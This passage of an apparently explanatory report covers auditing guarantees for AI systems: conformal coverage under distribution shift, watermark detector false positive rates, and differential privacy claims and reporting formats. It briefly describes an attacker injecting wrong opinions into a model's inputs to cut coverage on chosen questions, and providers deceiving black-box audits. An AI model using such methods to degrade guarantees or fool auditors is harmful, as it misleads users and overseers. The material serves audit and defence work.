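The biggest drop in coverage comes from a small medical study. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated their prediction sets on 60 of its patients. The promised coverage was again 90%, but actual coverage ranged from 80% to 98% across the five models on 61 other Vellore patients, and from 21% to 25% on 97 patients from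 a hospital in Boston.

In Vellore, 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 measurements, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test rather than a formal validation, which seems right.

With logistic regression, every prediction set in Boston contained exactly one label, and coverage was 23.7%, the same as the share of patients with the disease. The model had probably labelled everyone as ill. XGBoost returned an empty set for 53% of the patients, which an auditor could have noticed without knowing any diagnoses.

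The 80% coverage in Vellore, also from logistic regression, is less worrying. Eniolade attributes it to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the theorem holds even when those are inaccurate. With so few patients for calibration and testing, chance alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

### What reweighting repairs

A developer can correct the threshold without new labels if the mix of cases is the only thing that has changed. Suppose half of the calibration patients are over 65, and the threshold covers 82% of them and 98% of the younger patients, or 90% overall. If 80% of the patients in deployment are over 65, coverage falls to 85.2%. Weighted conformal prediction corrects the threshold by weighting each calibration patient by their age group's share of deployment patients divided by its share of calibration patients. Older patients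 get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and younger ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. If the calibration cases have weights r₁ to rₙ and the new case has weight r, the score of calibration case i counts for a share of

rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ + r).

The new case's own share is assigned to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the score at which the running total of shares, starting from the lowest score, first reaches 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary method.

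The repair works only if patients with the same inputs are as likely to have the disease as before, and calibration included every kind of patient who appears in deployment. The developer must also know the weights. Developers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. Lin and colleagues explain that this works badly for prompts, which vary in too many ways. A prompt unlike any in the calibration data can get such a large weight that the prediction set must include every possible answer. Their method instead compares prompts by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration data. On a broad set of exam questions, it gave more reliable coverage than the ordinary method.

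Reweighting would not have fixed any of the three failures above. In the studies of temperature and of other models' answers, the questions did not change, so every weight would be 1 and the threshold would stay the same. In Boston, the filled-in values contained no information about the patients, so patients with the same inputs no longer had the disease at the same rate as before.

New labelled cases from deployment would help in all three, because the developer could recalibrate under the real conditions. If the settings may vary within a known list, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each setting and using the highest threshold. Coverage then stays at 90% or more under every setting on the list, but the prediction sets are larger. But an attacker who controls what the model reads can create conditions that are not on any list.

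### How a watermark detector decides

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models will add one to comply with the EU's AI Act. The announcement gives no false positive rate, although a false positive could lead a school to wrongly accuse a student of using AI.

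One simple watermark design uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, at each position. The model favours green tokens, and anyone with the key can count them. In an unwatermarked text of 256 tokens, about 64 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. The detector calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one in unwatermarked text, and flags the text if the p-value is below the promised false positive rate.

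Suppose 100 of the 256 tokens are green, which is 5.2 standard deviations above the average. Early detectors used a z-test, which treats the count as normally distributed and gives a p-value of about one in ten million. The exact binomial calculation gives about one in two million, so the z-test makes this result look five times rarer than it is.

### Repeated phrases

Both calculations assume that the 256 tokens are independent draws. But the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so a repeated phrase gets the same result every time. Suppose the green list depends on the two preceding tokens, and a text contains a run of 52 line breaks, 50 of which follow two others. For one key in four, the green list after two line breaks includes the line break, so all 50 count as green. About 51 of the other 206 tokens are also green, for a total of about 101. The detector then assigns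 a probability below one in a million to a result that occurs with one key in four.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested the false positive rates of two types of watermark detector on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys, or a million checks for each setting. Earlier work had used only about 500 texts. With z-tests, the observed rates, which the paper graphs but doesn't list, were much higher than promised. The gap was smaller when the key used more preceding tokens, because long sequences repeat less often. The paper also reports an ordinary text about a genus of insects, full of line breaks, that had a p-value of 10^−21.

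Their corrected detector uses exact tests instead of z-tests and counts each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. Its observed rates matched the promised ones, except for a slight excess when the green list was the same at every position.

In *ByteMark* (October 2026), Wang and Li tested a watermark detector on human text at a promised false positive rate of 2.28%. When they counted repeated combinations, the observed rate was 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German text. When they counted each combination only once, the rate was between 1.9% and 2.4% on all five text collections they tested.

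Removing repeats within a text may not be enough. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that some phrases are common throughout a language, so a key that favours them can give misleading p-values on many texts. Its remedy is to try many keys and keep one whose p-values behave well on unwatermarked text. An auditor should then test the chosen key on different texts, just as an attack threshold chosen after seeing the scores should be tested on separate data.

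### One key or all keys

A detector's false-alarm rate can meet the promised limit on average over all keys and still exceed it for the key in use. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (September 2026) give a deliberately bad example in *AUTOMARK*. The key divides the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, any given text has a 1% chance of a false alarm. But if the full stop falls in the first class, the detector flags most human writing. Prediction sets have the same kind of problem, because the theorem averages over random draws of the calibration set and the developer draws only one.

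They therefore propose a stricter requirement. For any population of texts without a watermark, at most 5% of keys may have a false positive rate above the promised one. Their test works key by key:

1. Draw 1,000 random keys.
2. For each key, run the detector on 20,000 newly sampled texts without a watermark. Mark the key as suspect if a key that met the promised rate would produce so many false alarms less than 1% of the time.
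3. Reject the detector if significantly more keys are suspect than the requirement allows. Up to 5% of keys may be bad and about 1% of the others will look bad by chance, so around 60 suspect keys are acceptable.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that two well-known watermarks, AAR and SynthID, failed in the configurations they tested, while a third, TextSeal, passed. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID, but they used their own implementation with a normal approximation, so the result may not apply to the detectors that companies run. They also tested 52 watermarks designed by AI agents and found that 23 would have failed without a safety margin. Multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough for nearly all of the 52 to pass, so most of the failures were small.

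Multiplying every p-value by 20 guarantees that at most 5% of keys exceed the promised false positive rate, provided the detector is valid on average over keys. The average false positive rate is then at most a twentieth of the promised rate, and at most one key in 20 can have a rate more than 20 times the average. On paraphrased text, this correction lowered the share of watermarks detected by 16.3 percentage points on average, compared with the smallest multiplier that passed the test.

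Even a detector that passes may be using one of the bad keys. If the developer allows it, the auditor should also test the deployed key directly.

### How many clean texts an audit needs

When errors are rare, an audit needs a great many samples. If a detector has a false positive rate of p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent clean texts is (1 − p)^n. To support a promise of one in a million at 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 5% when p is 0.000001. That gives

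n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 3.0 million.

Small tests therefore provide little evidence about rare errors. *TANGO* (2026), which presents a watermark for models that fill in masked words, reports no false alarms in 500 texts at a threshold where a normal distribution predicts about three in 100,000. The upper 95% limit on the true rate is 0.74%, more than 200 times the predicted rate. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a million Wikipedia passages. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size could support a promised false-alarm rate no lower than about three in a million.

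Testing on three million texts is also hard on an honest developer. A detector with a true rate of exactly one in a million would produce about three false alarms on average, and would produce none, and so pass, only 5% of the time. The auditor can use more texts and allow a few false alarms, but must choose the allowed number beforehand.

| False alarms allowed | Clean texts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 2 million | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 10 million |
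|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% | 99% |

Refuting a false promise can take much less testing. Four false alarms in a million texts are enough to reject a promised rate of one in a million, and a detector with a true rate of one in 100,000 would typically produce about ten false alarms in that many texts.

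The texts have to be independent, so testing ten keys on the same 100,000 texts provides less evidence than testing a million separate texts. Testing one text under millions of keys takes little compute, but it measures only the average error rate over keys. The auditor also has to know that the texts are unwatermarked. Writing from before language models is a safe choice, but it may differ from what people write now, in which case the measured rate may not apply to current texts.

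### Averages that hide failing groups

In the example with older and younger patients, the prediction sets achieved the promised 90% coverage overall but covered only 82% of the patients over 65. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage only for the whole population. To guarantee 90% for each group, the developer can calibrate the sets separately for each group. Vellore and Jha describe a version that does this for each possible label, so that patients with a disease and patients without it both get the promised coverage. Every group then needs its own calibration cases. If the promised coverage is 90%, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no valid threshold, so its prediction sets must include every possible answer.

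An attacker can choose which group of questions loses coverage. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who didn't know the right answers and showed the wrong opinions only for the 10% of questions where the models were least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An auditor who measured only the overall rate might have attributed the drop to a small calibration set.

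For watermark detectors, one such group is AI-written text without a watermark. In an early experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, an AI agent designed a detector with a promised false positive rate of 1%, but checked that rate only on human writing in English. The detector looked for the watermark and also used a classifier trained to recognise AI writing in general. It flagged 31% of AI-written replies that had no watermark.

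Their later key-by-key test includes such replies, along with Wikipedia articles in ten languages, but it still averages the false positive rate over all the texts. Each language makes up 5% of them. A detector with a false positive rate of 10% on Swahili and 0.5% on everything else would average just under 1%, so it could pass.

The auditor should therefore list the groups that matter before testing and report a rate and confidence limits for each. The sample sizes above apply to each group separately, so checking a rate of one in a million in ten languages takes at least 30 million clean texts. With a Bonferroni correction for the ten languages, each limit should hold at 99.5% confidence, which raises the minimum to about 53 million texts. For less common languages, an auditor may only be able to support a much weaker promise.

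## Reporting the guarantee a model achieves

An audit can't give the exact epsilon a private model achieves, though people usually want a single number. The true epsilon lies between the measured lower bound and the proved upper bound. Suppose an attack gives a lower bound of 1.2 and the proof gives an upper bound of 4.4. A better attack might raise the lower bound, and the upper bound holds only if all the proof's assumptions do. The midpoint, 2.8, isn't an estimate of the true epsilon, because neither calculation makes the middle of the range more likely than its ends.

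If an assumption fails, the upper bound of 4.4 no longer holds. The true epsilon could then be any value from 1.2 up, and no number of failed attacks can restore the upper bound.

The two bounds may also apply to different attackers. A lower bound from an attacker who saw every training step doesn't show that an outsider with only the final model could do as well.

### What to put in place of one number

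The auditor should report both bounds and the status of every assumption. The upper bound needs its delta, its neighbouring rule, the unit it protects and the attacker it allows for. The lower bound needs the attacker, the number of trials, the confidence level and the formula.

An assumption is "checked" if someone has confirmed it in the released version's code, "measured" if an experiment supports it to a stated precision, "broken" if the code or an experiment contradicts it, and "unknown" if nobody has looked or the provider refused access. A measured assumption can change the upper bound. If tests show only that the noise is at least 99% as wide as stated, the auditor should recalculate the bound with the narrower noise, which raises a μ of 1 to about 1.01. The report must list any unknown assumption as a condition next to the upper bound.

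NIST's example of a claim that needs this treatment is a software vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee this. With an epsilon of 4 and a delta of zero, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could still detect up to 55% of the records present. The guidelines by Near and colleagues, which replaced a December 2023 draft, are meant to help organisations judge such claims consistently. They arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common privacy hazards. An auditor can use both to look for missing assumptions, but still has to find out which hazards affect the system being audited.

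### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example wording | What a user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A valid lower bound is above the claimed value, or the attack's error rates break the claimed trade-off curve | "The claimed epsilon of 2 is false for this system. Epsilon is at least 2.5, at 95% confidence." | The lower bound only, until someone proves a new upper bound |
| Not refuted by an audit of known power | The attack found no violation, no assumption is known to be broken, and the audit caught a planted fault | "We found no violation of the claimed epsilon of 4.4. The same audit detected a version with half the noise." | The proved bound, if the unknown assumptions hold, and some evidence against faults as large as the planted one |
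| Void | An assumption is broken and no other proof covers the system | "The proof doesn't apply, because the code shuffles the data. We know of no valid upper bound." | Nothing in the certificate |
| Replaced by a weaker guarantee with a measured premise | A weaker assumption takes the place of the broken one, and someone has measured whether it holds | "If an attack survives six changed characters at most 5% of the time, one altered copy defeats it at least 92.9% of the time. We measured the 5% on two types of attack." | The weaker guarantee, for cases like those measured |

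Even when a claim is void, the claimed epsilon may still be correct. If a developer shuffles the data and the measured bound stays below the claimed epsilon, the audit has not shown that the model leaks more than claimed, but there is no reason to believe the claim either. Reporting "no leakage found" would mislead readers.

The network in the July 2026 audit of Hessian-based removal would get this verdict, because its regulariser was far smaller than the theorem requires.

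The second verdict requires a test of the audit's power, such as the planted bugs described earlier. Without one, the auditor should publish the measured bound without a verdict. An auditor who tests many systems should also use a stricter confidence level or a second set of runs before publishing a refutation, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each system tested, as it does with each repeated audit of one system.

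The fourth verdict applies to repairs like the one to SmoothLLM's certificate, which replaced the assumption that altered attacks always fail with a measured success rate. If a developer instead offers a new proof, for example under a different neighbouring rule, the audit starts again because the developer has made a new claim.

### Formats for the privacy number

The format of a privacy claim affects how easily an audit can refute it. The table shows four ways to report Gaussian noise with a μ of 1. The last column gives the highest detection rate each entry allows for an attack with a 1% false positive rate.

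| Format | Entry | Highest detection rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon and delta | 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001 | about 80% |
| Full trade-off curve | A graph or a table of error rates | 9.2% |
| μ | 1 | 9.2% |
| Operationally equivalent epsilon | 2.2 at a false positive rate of 1% | 9.2% |

An attack that detected 30% of the canaries at that false positive rate would refute the last three entries but not the first. A developer who publishes only an epsilon and a delta states a weaker guarantee than the proof supports, and one that is harder to refute.

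Comparing epsilons at different deltas can also mislead. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion is more private than with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of one in 100,000. The μ values are 1.26 and 1.31, respectively, and a lower μ means more privacy.

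They propose reporting μ instead. Their software calculates the exact trade-off curve from the training settings, then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never shows more privacy than the exact one. It can also measure the gap between the two curves, which they call regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the best attack's advantage (its detection rate minus its false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. They expect regret this small for DP-SGD with independent sampling, at least 400 steps and a noise level σ of at least 2.

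For one CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.4% accuracy, they calculate a μ of 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, this limits the true positive rate to 61%, while the corresponding epsilon and delta would allow 99.95%. A table in the same paper lists 1.3 for what appears to be the same model, but the usual approximation for many small steps gives 1.56, so the table is probably wrong. Readers can check this only because the paper also gives the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, which any privacy report should include.

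μ is a poor summary of mechanisms that don't behave like Gaussian noise. Randomized response with an epsilon of 1 needs a μ of 1.23, and a reader who converted that back at a delta of 0.00001 would get an epsilon of about 5.6. If the only known guarantee is a single epsilon with a positive delta, there may be no finite μ. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest available guarantee in such cases, along with the usual epsilon and delta.

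Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, propose a number on the familiar epsilon scale. They choose a false positive rate α and look up the highest detection rate g that the original guarantee allows there. The operationally equivalent epsilon is the smallest epsilon that, with a delta of zero, would allow the same detection rate:

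ε_α = max( ln(g/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − g)) ).

With a μ of 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, g is 26% and ε_α is about 1.65. This doesn't mean the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 1.65, because the two guarantees match only at that false positive rate.

Their main example is the 2020 US census. For the population counts used to redraw voting districts, the Census Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61, at a delta of one in 10 billion. The bureau's original proof uses another measure of privacy loss. The bureau converted the losses for people and housing units to epsilon separately, then added the results, 17.14 and 2.47. Combining the losses before converting them gives 17.44, which was already in the bureau's budget document. Under either epsilon, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker detecting almost every record at a false positive rate of 1%. Under the original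 proof, the limit at that rate is 70% of records.

| False positive rate | Highest detection rate under the original proof | Operationally equivalent epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 |

Terada and colleagues conclude that the census's privacy should not be judged mainly by its epsilon of 19.61. That seems right, but an epsilon of 2.94 could sound too reassuring, since the proof still allows a detection rate of about 95% at that value. A Gaussian approximation, which they don't treat as proved, puts the best attack's detection rate at 74%. Under the same approximation, the equivalent epsilon rises from 3.89 at a false positive rate of 1% to about 6.6 at one in 10,000. Terada and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the range of equivalent epsilons over a stated interval of false positive rates, together with the original guarantee.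 For the census, the range is 2.93 to 4.25 for rates between 1% and 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover state population totals, because the bureau published them exactly.

The format can even reverse a comparison between two mechanisms. Terada and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak, at the same variance. Laplace noise looks more private when measured by epsilon (1 against 4.49), but Gaussian noise does when measured by μ (0.71 against 1.03). Which one protects records better depends on the attack's false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the best attack detects 2.7% of records under Laplace noise and 5.3% under Gaussian noise. At 25%, it detects 63% under Laplace noise and 51% under Gaussian noise.

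Near and colleagues note that a full curve is harder to interpret and compare than a single number, so most readers need a summary. For DP-SGD, a sensible report would give μ, the training settings that determine it, and the highest detection rate at one or two false positive rates. It can also include epsilon and delta for comparison with older work.

### What an attacker could learn about a person

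Detection rates measure membership inference, which isn't always the main concern. Almost everyone is in a census, for example, so an attacker would rather learn someone's income or ethnicity. In *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) measure these risks with "reconstruction advantage", the difference between how often an attacker's guess about a person is right when the data includes that person's record and how often it would be right if someone else's record replaced it. The guess can be about membership, one attribute or a whole record, and the analyst decides how close it must be to count as right.

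The subtraction separates leakage from ordinary inference. If a model shows that smoking is linked to cancer, an attacker can make better guesses about smokers who were never in the data, and that should not count as a leak. For a μ of 1, the advantage is at most 38 percentage points. A reader who knew only the epsilon of 4.4 could conclude only that the advantage is at most 98 points.

Some earlier bounds limit the attacker's success rate itself, based on how often someone could guess correctly from population statistics. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that these bounds can fail when the attacker also knows something about the target. Suppose the most common diagnosis affects 10% of patients. With a μ of 1, the older calculation gives an attacker at most a 39% chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis. But someone who knows the patient's age and medication might be right 40% of the time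 without using the model. Starting from 40%, the correct limit is about 77%. An auditor should therefore base the starting rate on everything an attacker is likely to know.

The paper's tightest bound requires full knowledge of the mechanism, and its general bound can greatly overestimate the risk. The paper tests its auditing method only on local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before the collector receives it.

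### When the provider may be dishonest

A provider who wants to pass an audit can behave differently from one who has made a mistake. *Curator Attack* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found that four black-box auditing methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, could pass overstated privacy claims and sometimes rejected valid ones. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no amount of black-box querying can establish a privacy guarantee if the trainer is determined to deceive the auditor.

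A statistically valid refutation is still evidence against a dishonest provider's guarantee, but a pass is only weak evidence for it. The auditor should ask for the source code, train the test models on independent machines and report who ran each part. If the provider refuses, the auditor can't tell whether the affected assumptions hold and can't give the second verdict.

A trainer can also use cryptography to prove that a model was trained privately. The trainer first commits to the data, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves to a checker that each step the privacy proof relies on was carried out correctly. For DP-SGD, the checker has to verify nearly all of the training computation. In work that first appeared in December 2025, Bell and colleagues found a way to reduce this work for convex losses. Their algorithm minimises a series of loss functions and adds noise to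 each solution. Checking that a solution is close to a minimum takes much less work than finding it, and the privacy proof doesn't otherwise depend on how the trainer found the solution.

For n records and d parameters, the checker verifies n gradients and d · ⌈log₂ n⌉ noise values. With 60,000 records, that is 60,000 gradients, plus 16 noise values for each parameter. In a test with logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, verification took about three hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours for the earlier approach.

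The method can produce a record that anyone can check if it has a trusted source of public randomness, but the version Bell and colleagues tested doesn't produce one. It also doesn't cover the nonconvex losses of deep networks. A proof of correct training doesn't rule out that the provider leaked the data in some other way.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published terms don't mention formal guarantees.

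### A sample report

The system and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier that predicts missed hospital appointments, version 3.1, trained on 40,000 visit records |
| Claim | μ of 1, or an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001, for adding or removing one visit record |
| Basis of the claim | DP-SGD on the full dataset for 400 steps, with σ = 20 and a clipping length of 1; the proof allows the attacker to see every step |
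| Meaning | At a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can detect more than 9.3% of the records present |
| Unit | One visit; for a patient with three visits, the maximum, epsilon is 16.7 |
| Assumptions checked | Neighbouring rule, use of the full dataset at every step, division by a fixed constant, release of the final model only |
| Assumptions measured | With the noise off, an oversized gradient moved the sum by exactly 1; the noise was at least 99.9% as wide as stated |
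| Assumptions broken | None found |
| Assumptions unknown | Whether rounding in the 32-bit noise routine reveals anything; whether the provider used the audited code for the released model |
| Attacker | Inserts a gradient of length 1 in one coordinate and sees every step |
| Trials | 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, on the auditor's machines; threshold fixed beforehand |
| Result | 255 detections and 52 false alarms |
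| Measured lower bound | Epsilon of at least 1.2 at a delta of 0.00001, by the direct formula, at 95% confidence |
| Test of the audit | With the noise halved, 98 detections and no false alarms in the same number of runs, which would refute a μ of 1 |
| Verdict | Not refuted by an audit of known power |
| What users can rely on | An epsilon of at most 4.4 per visit, if both unknown assumptions hold |

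The gap between 1.2 and 4.4 comes from the direct formula, which gives a low epsilon here even though the attack was nearly optimal. With a μ of 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, the best possible attack detects only 26% of canaries, and the audit came very close to that.

The planted fault shows why it helps to claim a μ. Halving the noise raises the true epsilon to about 10. With the fault in place, the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is 0.37% and the lower confidence limit on the detection rate is 8%. A μ of 1 allows a detection rate of at most 4.7% at that false positive rate, so the audit catches the fault. But the same runs give a direct lower bound on epsilon of only 3.1, so they would have missed the fault if the provider had claimed an epsilon of 4.4 and no μ.

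### When to audit again

A verdict applies to one version of a system under stated conditions. The following changes should trigger a new audit, or at least a new check of the part affected:

- The provider changes the training code, a software library, the hardware or the number format. The auditor should recheck the assumptions and repeat the attack, since even a routine update can change how a library averages gradients.
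- The model gets more training on the same private data. In the sample, a second run with a μ of 1 would raise the total μ to √2 and epsilon from 4.4 to 6.6.
- The provider releases something new, such as an earlier checkpoint, training logs or a setting tuned on private data.
- One person can contribute more records than before. If the limit in the sample rose from three visits to five, the guarantee for a whole patient would weaken from a μ of 3 to a μ of 5.
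- A removal request is larger than the certificate allows, or the provider changes the removal procedure.
- The users, the inputs or the model's settings change. Promised error rates and coverage then need new samples, even if the model's weights are the same.
- A new type of attack appears. Any premise measured on older attacks, like the one for SmoothLLM, needs measuring again.
- Someone publishes a stronger privacy attack or finds an error in the proof. If the auditor has kept the trained models, a new attack on their outputs may need no further training runs.
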